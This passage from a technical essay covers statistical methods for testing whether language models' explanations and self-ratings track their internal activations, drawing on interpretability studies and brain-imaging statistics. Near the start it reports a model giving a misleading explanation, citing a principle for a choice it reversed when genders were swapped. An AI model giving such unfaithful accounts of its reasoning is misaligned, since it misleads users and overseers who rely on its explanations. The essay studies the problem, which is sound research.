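If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, that is 30 per cent of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30).

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and had five observer models predict their answers. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

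Randomness in a model's answers limits the possible gain but explains only part of the shortfall. For the open model Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent, but the measured gain was 36 per cent.

An explanation can be useful without coming from the model's own workings. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Part of that advantage may come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, although the one family that doesn't produce such reasoning also had an advantage. But the substitutes achieved gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the originals,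 so about nine-tenths of the benefit could come from a model with no access to the first model's internals. This is what one would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's argument if models have good general theories of how such decisions are made.

A rating or a weight is more practical than a prediction gain for correlating with H, because either one gives a separate number for each case. The gain for a single case depends on a handful of right and wrong guesses, so it works better as a check on a whole set of explanations.

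### Neurons, learned features and probe directions

The choice of H also involves assumptions. Using neurons assumes that each one can be interpreted on its own. Using sparse autoencoder features assumes that only a few concepts are active at once and that a second network can recover them. Using a probe direction requires the researcher to have named the right property and the network to represent it linearly. The examples used to fit the probe should also differ only in that property.

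For several years, most researchers avoided studying individual neurons. Anthropic (2023), the company that develops Claude, judged that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. On that view, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them, and they use a sparse autoencoder to do this.

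In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the early image model made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe.

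Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as at the texts that activate it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. Its effect on the output shows the connection, since it promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

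This is a good reason to include neurons among the columns of a study, but even when a neuron has only one job, many other neurons may share that job. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A report may therefore correlate only weakly with any single neuron, even if it depends strongly on the concept that many neurons represent together.

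If the researcher knows what H should measure and has labelled examples, a probe is usually a better instrument than neurons or sparse features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The expert cue suits a probe because the researcher can easily produce prompts with and without it. Neurons and sparse features are more useful for searching widely, when nobody knows in advance which variable drove the answer.

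### Ratings and probes in 800 conversations

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) is the closest existing study to a brain-wide association study of a model's reports, although the reports are about states, not reasons. It tested whether eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, could rate four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each name labels a direction in the model's activations, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, on topics from sourdough baking to a rejected job application. The resulting 8,000 responses came from only 800 conversations and eight models.

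To build a probe for wellbeing, they had each model answer 20 neutral questions twice, once told to be happy and once told to be sad, and averaged the activations over each response. The probe direction v is the difference between the happy and sad averages, with each coordinate divided by its variance so that a few highly variable ones don't dominate. The score at any token is the dot product of v and that token's activation h. They built the other three probes the same way.

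The researchers then checked the probes without using ratings. When they steered a model towards and away from happiness, for example, a separate judge model usually picked the happier response. Across all models and states, the judge's median accuracy was 82 per cent. The instructions may still have introduced other differences. Those to be bored also asked for minimal responses, and those to be interested asked for elaboration, so the interest probe may partly measure how much detail the model gives.

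After every response, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". This kept the questions and ratings out of the real conversation. For each rating, they averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than sampling a single digit. A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 gets a rating of 5.3.

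They related the ratings to the probe scores with a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each group of rows can have its own level and trend. For one model and one state, it is:

R = β₀ + β₁ log t + β₂H + u + v log t + w + error

Here t is the turn, from 1 to 10, and β₁ captures any general drift in the ratings. The terms u and v (unrelated to the probe direction) give each conversation its own starting level and drift, and w gives each topic its own level. β₂ is the remaining association between rating and probe score. Without the drift terms, ratings and probe scores that both rise over ten turns would appear related even if they were unrelated at any given turn.

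The researchers read H both as an average over the response before the question and at the token where the model starts to answer it. Before the question, H had little relation to the rating. For wellbeing, interest and focus, the probe scores fell over the ten turns while the ratings rose. Of the 32 pairs of model and state, 13 showed a significant positive association before the question, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variance in the rating. After the question, 19 pairs showed one, and the average was 13.6 per cent. Both averages leave out the pairs that failed the significance test, so the figures for all 32 would probably be lower.

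Unlike the first reading, the second comes from a single token at the start of a message, so the researchers also read H at the start of the model's next ordinary response. The rating had almost no association with the probe score there. The question had shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to that point. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it by the same amount, so the shift doesn't depend on the question mentioning a feeling.

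Even the 13.6 per cent may overstate how closely the ratings track the internal variable. The probe score taken after the question comes from the same pass through the network that produces the digit, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to write. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this.

Steering along a state's own probe direction was more encouraging, moving the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs. The average change for each state was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions of the same size. Four of the eight probe effects in these models were larger than the effect of any random direction.

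But the ratings were not specific to the state in question. A rating correlated most strongly with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with its own. Similarity between the probes explained little of this. A finer comparison of the sizes of the associations did find that ratings were more strongly associated with their own probes, by slightly more than chance would produce. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of how the user seemed as to their ratings of how "the assistant" seemed.

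Steering alone would have given Martorell and Bianchi good grounds for saying that the models report these states, but they also checked whether the reports were specific to the state being rated. All eight models are small by current standards, so larger ones might do better, but specificity didn't improve with size in this range. A study of stated reasons needs the same check. The weight a model says it gave to the expert should follow the probe for the expert's opinion more closely than probes for other variables, such as the difficulty of the question.

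### When to read the internal state

Reading H after the question made the ratings look nearly seven times as informative. A stated reason should be compared with the state that produced the answer. The researcher should therefore read H while the model is computing the answer, before any request for an explanation, and then make the request in a copy of the conversation. A second reading during the explanation can show how the report forms, but it can't replace the first. The same timing rule applies when researchers inject a state to see whether the model reports it.

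If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the computation extends over many tokens, and no single token is obviously the right place to measure the internal variable. The researcher can choose the tokens in advance, such as the last one before the answer, or average the measurement over the reasoning. Trying many positions and keeping the one with the highest correlation would favour chance results, as would keeping the strongest feature from a pilot.

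Timing is easier to control in a network than in a person. Martorell and Bianchi cite studies in which reporting an emotion changed people's emotional response, and a psychologist can't recover the original response. In a typical language model, later text can't alter the activations at earlier tokens. The question produces new activity at new tokens, but the attention heads can still draw on the earlier activity. A report could therefore reflect the earlier state even after the probe score has moved by 3 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi looked for this but found no strong evidence of it.

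### How noise shrinks a correlation

Even a well-chosen measure contains noise. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between subjects, and researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same subjects twice. The psychologist Charles Spearman described its effect on correlations more than a century ago. If the errors in H and R are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then:

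observed r = true r × √(reliability of H × reliability of R)

Marek and colleagues give a reliability of 0.48 for brain connectivity in the children's data and 0.90 for the cognitive tests. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.25 × √(0.48 × 0.90), or about 0.16. Detecting this weaker correlation at P < 0.05 with 80 per cent power would take about 290 children, compared with about 125 if both measures were perfectly reliable. But noise can't be the main reason that brain correlations are small, because cortical thickness has a reliability above 0.96 and its associations with behaviour were less robust than those of connectivity.

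Noise in behavioural scores can make predictions from brain data less accurate than the attenuation formula suggests. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added random noise to the test scores of 550 people and predicted the scores from brain connectivity. Cutting the reliability of a cognitive score from about 0.9 to 0.6 reduced the variance explained from 23 to 12 per cent, whereas the formula gives about 15 per cent. This is probably because a model trained on noisy scores also learns some of the noise. In a separate dataset, models predicting age were about as accurate when trained on 652 people with a reliability of 0.81 as when trained on 4,450 people with a reliability of 0.49.

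The usual test of reliability is to measure twice. A network's activations score close to 1 on this test, but that overstates how well H measures the intended property. A probe depends on which examples the researcher used to fit it, and 20 questions is a small set. A better test is to divide the examples in half, fit a probe to each half and correlate the two sets of scores across cases. For sparse features, the researcher can train a second autoencoder from a different seed and check whether it finds a matching feature.

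Much of the remaining noise is in R. When Martorell and Bianchi let the models sample a digit, the wellbeing rating correlated at 0.31 with the probe's reading after the question. When they used the probability-weighted average of the digits instead, the correlation was 0.44. By the formula, the correlation would differ by this much if the sampled digit were half as reliable as the average. Changes in the prompt add to the noise. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four versions that differed only in the order of the attributes and options, and sampled three responses to each. Two of the 12 responses chosen at random named the same attribute only 62 per cent of the time.

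Averaging several reports reduces this noise. If one report has reliability ρ and the errors are independent, the average of k reports has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, averaging four reports raises reliability to 0.8, and averaging ten raises it to 0.91.

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how much of a weak result noise could explain. Plunkett and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's used weights from only 50 choices per character, so the estimates contain error. But the estimates correlated at 0.84 with the intended weights, and a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The estimates' reliability must therefore be at least 0.84², or 0.71. Correcting for their noise can raise their correlation with the stated weights from 0.54 to at most 0.54/0.84, or 0.64.

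The correction isn't valid when H and R share errors, as they may when a probe score and a rating come from the same token. Shared errors can raise the observed correlation above the true one. High reliability also doesn't show that a measure tracks the intended variable. A probe that consistently detects elaboration instead of interest would still give similar scores when fitted twice.

Noise is unlikely to explain the weak link that Martorell and Bianchi found before the question. The 2.0 per cent of variance explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to that size only if the product of the two measures' reliabilities were about 0.08, and even in the children's brain data that product is 0.43.

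## Testing thousands of features without being misled by chance

A probe yields one candidate for H, but a search through a sparse autoencoder's features yields tens of thousands, and some of them will correlate with the reported reason R by chance. Brain research has a well-known example of the false findings that result when researchers don't allow for this.

### The dead salmon

An fMRI brain scanner records a signal related to blood flow in thousands of small cubes, called voxels. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods, counting a voxel as active at P < 0.001. Sixteen passed,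 several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

When nothing differs between the two conditions, a test at this threshold still gives a positive result once in 1,000 times, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels would be expected to pass by chance. Finding sixteen is not much more surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the images, as was standard, which made neighbouring voxels share their noise and false positives appear in clumps. When they corrected for the number of tests, by either of two methods, no voxel passed, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 0.25.

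If a living person had been in the scanner, researchers could easily have mistaken the same sixteen voxels for a real finding. In the later journal article, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain imaging papers from 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 papers had, compared with only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

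An autoencoder with 32,000 features makes the problem larger. If none of them is related to R, testing each at P < 0.05 produces 32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/32,000, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5 per cent.

In small samples, correlations that pass a threshold this strict are exaggerated, but researchers can easily run enough prompts to avoid this. By the sample-size formula given earlier, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ roughly quadruples the number of cases needed for 80 per cent power. The number rises from about 85 to 335 for a true correlation of 0.3, and from about 780 to 3,200 for 0.1.

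Excluding even one false positive is more than a search for candidates requires. A researcher who plans to test each candidate again by intervention can tolerate a list in which one entry in twenty is wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For m tests and a target rate q, it works as follows:

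1. Sort the P-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the P-value in position k a threshold of k × q/m.
3. Find the last position at which the P-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result before it.

Here are five P-values with q = 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01 for all of them.

| Position | P-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg? | Passes Bonferroni? |
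|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | No | No |

Without any correction, four would have passed. The fourth p-value is 0.001 above its threshold. If it had been 0.039, it would have passed, and so would the third, even if the third had been 0.035, which is above its own threshold.

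The procedure estimates what share of the results that pass a cut-off are false positives. With a cut-off of t, m tests yield at most about m × t false positives on average. For five tests, a cut-off of 0.041 would give 5 × 0.041 = 0.205 false positives among the four results that pass, or just over 5 per cent. A cut-off of 0.012 would give 0.06 among three, or 2 per cent.

*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that the threshold for the smallest P-value is the same under both methods. Further down the list, the thresholds differ greatly. Suppose 640 of the 32,000 features have P-values of 0.001 or less. Chance would produce about 32 of these, which is 5 per cent of the 640, so all 640 pass. Under Bonferroni, each would need a P-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

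Neither method can correct P-values that were wrong to begin with. The earlier example of 8,000 responses from 800 conversations had a design effect of 3.7. If an analyst measures H once per conversation but treats the responses as independent, every test statistic is too large by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. A feature's estimate would then pass the Bonferroni threshold at only 2.5 true standard errors from zero, instead of the required 4.8. Out of 32,000 unrelated features, about 400 would pass.

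### When features are correlated

Autoencoder features often respond to the same texts, and many neurons can perform the same function, so the 32,000 tests are far from independent. The Bonferroni correction is still valid but stricter than necessary. If all the features were identical, for example, the study would effectively contain one test, and the right threshold would be 0.05. Bennett and colleagues made the same criticism of using the Bonferroni correction on voxels.

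The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target, q, when the tests are independent or positively correlated. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any kind of dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 32,000 features, that sum is about 11.

The false discovery rate is an average over all the datasets a study might have collected. When features are correlated, the proportion of false discoveries in individual datasets can vary widely around that average. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets of 10,000 features in which no feature had a real effect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure correctly found nothing in more than 95 per cent of them, but in some of the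 rest it marked up to a fifth of all the features as significant. In real data on about 65 metabolites, with the group labels shuffled, the share was occasionally as high as 85 per cent.

Even 2,000 significant features can all be false positives if the features are correlated, because one accident of sampling can push the whole group over the significance threshold. In Kanduri and colleagues' comparison of methods, Bonferroni produced the fewest false findings but missed the most real effects, while Benjamini-Hochberg did the reverse. Benjamini-Yekutieli fell between them.

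A permutation test sets a threshold that accounts for correlations among the features. The researcher shuffles the reports among the cases, leaves each case's activations intact, recomputes all 32,000 correlations between features and reports, and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold for the real data is the value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed. If the features are near-copies of one another, the maxima are lower and so is the threshold. Where several responses come from one conversation, the researcher has to shuffle whole conversations to avoid reintroducing pseudoreplication.

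### A decoy for every feature

Correlated features also make a significant result harder to interpret. Suppose one feature responds to expert opinions and another to formal language, and only the first is directly related to how much weight an explanation gives the expert. Experts' sentences tend to be formal, so both features correlate with R. All the methods above test features one at a time and would correctly count both as significant.

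Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed a method for a narrower question, which is whether a feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. For each feature, the researcher generates a decoy, or knockoff, from the real features and some random numbers, without looking at R. The decoys have to imitate the real features so well that exchanging any of them with their originals would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The researcher then fits one model that predicts R from features and decoys together, and gives each feature a score:

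W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones win by at least t. The researcher picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the features with W ≥ t. If 100 features beat their decoys by that margin and four lose by it, the ratio is 5/100, or 5 per cent.

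This method needs no P-values and works for any form of relation between features and outcome. Candès and colleagues applied it to data on the genetics of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. But the researcher has to know how the features are distributed. According to *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), errors in estimating that distribution raise the false discovery rate in proportion to their size. Geneticists have good models of how genetic variants occur together, but nobody has an equivalent for the features of a language model.

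*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) was the first study to apply knockoffs to autoencoder features. It used Pythia-70M, a small open model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at a single layer. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model, kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, and looked for those that helped predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. With a target rate of 10 per cent, 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features lost to their decoys by the same margin.

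This is a useful demonstration, but the 10 per cent is only approximate. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a normal distribution, so they are poor imitations of sparse features, which are exactly zero on most inputs. The third-highest scorer, for example, was active on only 5 per cent of the sentences. The activity filter also removed more than 98 per cent of the features before any testing. It didn't use the sentiment labels, so it didn't bias the test, but it could discard a feature that is strongly active on a few prompts.

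Enkhbayar's conclusion that three quarters of the tested features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow from the results. If two features carry the same information, neither adds much to the other, and both may fail to beat their decoys. The target was also a property of the text, not the model's answer or its stated reason, and the 129 features are only associated with sentiment. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) observe in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that controlling selection errors doesn't establish what happens to the output when someone changes a feature.

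### When nearly everything is significant

All these corrections protect against chance findings, and a large sample removes most of the chance variation anyway. The remaining problem is correlations that are real but negligible. With a million cases, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.001, so r = 0.002 is significant at P < 0.05 even though it explains 0.0004 per cent of the variance. Correcting for 32,000 tests raises the smallest significant correlation only to 0.0048.

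| Cases | Smallest significant r at P = 0.05 | Smallest significant r after Bonferroni for 32,000 tests | Variance explained by the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.23% |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 0.023% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | 0.0023% |

A network probably has many such correlations, because the prompt's length, topic and style slightly affect both its features and its explanations. With enough cases, most features might remain significant after any correction, so the test would rule out few of them.

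Other fields where data is easy to collect have had this problem. *Too Big to Fail* surveyed large-sample research on information systems and found that a substantial number of papers relied only on a low P-value and the sign of a coefficient to support their hypotheses. *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data* gives an example from the UK Biobank, with up to 28,804 people. The analysis could find at most 17 patterns linking cortical thickness to lifestyle risks. In large samples, nearly all of them were significant under one permutation test, although the later ones explained little and tended to be unstable when the researchers split the data in half.

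Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a minimum effect size before looking at the data and testing against that instead of zero. Suppose they decide that a correlation below 0.1 is too small to matter. With 10,000 cases and a Bonferroni correction for 32,000 one-sided tests, the observed correlation has to exceed about 0.146 to show that the true one is above 0.1. With a million cases, this threshold falls to about 0.105, and more data would bring it closer to 0.1 but never below.

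Noise shrinks observed effects, so the minimum should allow for that shrinkage. *Current best practices and future opportunities for reproducible findings using large-scale neuroimaging* cautions that a small observed effect doesn't necessarily mean the underlying association is unimportant. It also helps to state the effect on the scale of the report, for example as the number of points the expert's stated weight rises between prompts where H is low and prompts where it is high. Readers can judge whether two points out of 100 matter more easily than whether r = 0.1 does.

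### A random network as the control

Even a correlation of 0.3, well above any sensible minimum, is unimpressive if a network that had learned nothing would produce it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026) shows that this can happen. The researchers replaced all the learned weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated (P < 0.05) with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

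The correlations arose by chance, as in the salmon study, and the researchers expect an ordinary correction for multiple tests to remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a sentence containing "awful" remains distinguishable from one containing "superb", and the probe can learn the sentiment of the words for itself. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the activations really do contain information about the words.

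The researchers therefore propose comparing the trained network with random ones. They choose a statistic T, such as the accuracy of a probe, and compute it for the trained network. Then they randomise the weights B times, repeat the entire analysis on each random network, and calculate:

P = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, P is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 networks it can go as low as 0.0099.

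They applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by much smaller margins than they beat guessing. The third probe, on a small model called Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this probe, they randomised the layers but kept the learned embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between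 trained and random layers was clearly significant.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. Parts of speech, for instance, can largely be read from the tokens themselves, and can still be read after the tokens pass through random layers. A failure means that the probe's accuracy is not evidence that training put the information there.

Autoencoder features need the same check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on random versions of the Pythia models. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from the trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) found that features from the trained Pythia-1B scored only slightly better on interpretability than those from a random version, but that a few of them could predict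 labelled properties much better. The fact that a person or program can name a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it.

When a search covers thousands of features, it is more practical to make T a summary of the whole search, such as the largest correlation with R or the out-of-sample accuracy of a probe. Features don't correspond from one network to another, so the researcher can't compare them one by one. Even if they did, reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for a single feature would take about 640,000 random networks.

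The researchers call removing dead-salmon results "a low bar". Full randomisation destroys everything the network has learned, so a result that beats this baseline shows only that training affected the statistic. That effect may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer, and several incompatible explanations may pass this test equally well.

### What each null can rule out

A random network is one of several matched nulls, each of which removes something different. Researchers also commonly shuffle the labels, which here are the model's reports, or compare the chosen direction in the activations with random directions.

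| Null | What it destroys | What a result that beats it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled reports | The link between each case and its report | Luck, including the luck of searching many features | Whether the correlation comes only from the wording of the prompt |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | That the text and the architecture are enough to produce the result | Whether the model uses what it learned |
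| Random layers, learned embeddings | What the layers learned | That the embeddings are enough | Whether the model uses what the layers add |
| Random directions | The choice of direction | That almost any direction in this layer would do | Whether another learned direction would do as well |

Shuffling takes the least compute, because the researcher can reuse the stored activations. It is also the easiest test to pass when data are plentiful. With a million cases, correlations that are real but negligible would all pass.

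Random directions are useful because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If prompt length dominates that variation and also affects the reports, a random direction may also correlate with R. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) built an autoencoder from 131,072 random directions and found that steering along them had no interpretable effect on the output, even at late layers. Martorell and Bianchi's steering tests used 20 random directions per model, so a probe whose effect exceeded all of them reached P = 0.048 by the formula above. A random direction is still a lenient comparison for a probe, because the researcher has fitted the probe to labelled examples. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels is a fairer comparison.

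In the study of the planted expert, random weights are the most informative of these nulls. The researcher keeps the trained model's reports and runs the same prompts through a network with random weights. The expert's sentence changes that network's activations too, because it adds words to the prompt. If the trained model's explanations give the expert more weight when the sentence is present, some of the random network's features will correlate with those explanations, even though that network didn't produce them. Shuffling the reports wouldn't reveal the problem, because the correlation is real. Restricting the analysis to prompts that contain the sentence would remove this source of correlation, so any remaining relation between H and R would have to come from something other than the sentence's presence.

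## Relating many features to many reports, and replicating the result

Testing features one at a time works poorly if the model spreads a concept over many of them. Suppose the weight that explanations give the expert depends equally on 25 unrelated features, each correlated with it at 0.1. With 1,000 cases and a Bonferroni correction for 32,000 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so this search would probably find only one or two of the 25. Each feature accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the reports, but together they account for 25 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

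Combining measurements helped in the brain data too. Marek and colleagues used a weighted combination of connectivity measures to predict children's scores on a test of acquired knowledge. The predicted scores correlated at 0.39 with the actual ones in children whose data had not been used to fit the weights. The strongest single link was only 0.16.

### Predicting one report or a mixture of reports

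Ridge regression predicts one report from many features. If Hᵢ is the list of feature values for case i, the predicted report is Hᵢ·w, and the weights w are the ones that minimise:

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Hᵢ·w)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty with λ. When λ is 0, this is ordinary regression, which has no unique solution if there are more features than cases. A larger λ shrinks the weights towards zero and spreads weight across features that carry the same information. The researcher first puts all the features on the same scale, because the penalty would otherwise affect features with small values most.

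Canonical correlation analysis relates many features to several reports at once. Suppose each explanation states how much weight the model gave to the expert, to its own knowledge and to the wording of the options. H is now a table of cases by features, and R is a table of cases by stated weights. The analysis finds one list of weights for the features, a, and another for the reasons, b, that maximise:

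corr(Ha, Rb)

Ha and Rb each contain one score per case, and the correlation between them is the canonical correlation. The researcher can then extract a second pair of scores, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until there are as many pairs as columns in the smaller table.

| | Ridge regression | Canonical correlation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how well the features predict one stated reason | Find mixtures of features that vary with mixtures of reasons |
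| Output | One weight per feature and one predicted report per case | For each pair of mixtures, two lists of weights, two scores per case and a correlation |
| Possible result in the expert example | Activations predict the weight given to the expert at r = 0.4 | One mixture of features goes with high weight on the expert and low weight on the model's own knowledge |

Canonical correlation is useful when nobody knows in advance which reasons vary together. But the strongest mixture may have little to do with the expert. For example, if the model gives every reason a higher weight when the prompt is long, the first pair of scores may mainly reflect prompt length. Ridge regression is better for testing one particular reason.

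### Fitting noise

Both methods can fit data that contain no relation at all. Suppose a researcher has 200 cases and 100 features that are pure noise. In an ordinary regression, the expected share of the variance explained in those same cases is:

R² = p/(n − 1) = 100/199 ≈ 0.50

Here p is the number of features and n is the number of cases. Once the regression has matched the average report, the 200 reports can vary in only 199 independent ways, and each feature lets the regression match one more of them. An R² of 0.50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. In new cases, the expected correlation is zero, and the squared error is about twice that of guessing the average report every time.

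With 199 noise features, the regression would fit the 200 cases perfectly. A study with 10,000 prompts and 32,000 autoencoder features has more than three times as many features as prompts, so ordinary regression could reproduce any set of reports exactly. A ridge penalty reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

Canonical correlation overfits even more easily, because it can adjust the mix of reports as well as the mix of features. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* (Wang, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) related 162 measures of white matter to 43 scores on cognitive tests in the UK Biobank. With 50 people, the canonical correlation averaged 1.00 in the data used for fitting and −0.03 in people left out of the fitting.

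Marek and colleagues measured the same loss in much larger samples. They fitted weights to one half of the children and applied them to the other half, using both canonical correlation and support vector regression, a relative of ridge regression that ignores small errors. The average correlation was 0.46 in the half used for fitting and 0.17 in the other, so the variance explained fell from about 21 to 3 per cent. Even with about 2,000 children in each half, the weights varied from sample to sample.

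Predictions for new children were best after reducing the brain measures to a fairly small number of principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation between children as possible. Keeping the 5,000 to 15,000 measures that correlated best with the trait instead gave worse predictions. Combining measures also did little for traits that had only weak correlations with individual measures. Across the 41 traits, the accuracy of the combined prediction correlated at 0.79 with the size of the strongest individual correlations.

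A combined association can be statistically significant even when its weights are mostly noise. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated datasets whose true weights they knew. For a true canonical correlation of 0.3, they needed about 50 cases per feature, counting the columns of both tables as features, to keep the errors in the correlation and the weights below 10 per cent. Brain studies typically had about five cases per feature. Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 canonical correlations from 31 publications and found that the number of cases per feature explained 83 per cent of the variation in the reported strengths, so the published figures depended largely on how much each analysis could overfit.

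By this rule, a study relating 100 components of a network's activations to five stated weights needs about 5,250 independent prompts, and one using all 32,000 autoencoder features needs about 1.6 million.

### How many people are enough

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected to the comparison between 0.46 and 0.17. They argued that a correlation computed on the data used for fitting is not a valid estimate of an effect, so its fall in new data is not evidence that multivariate studies need thousands of people. When they shuffled the traits among participants, leaving nothing to predict, the in-sample correlation was still about 0.5.

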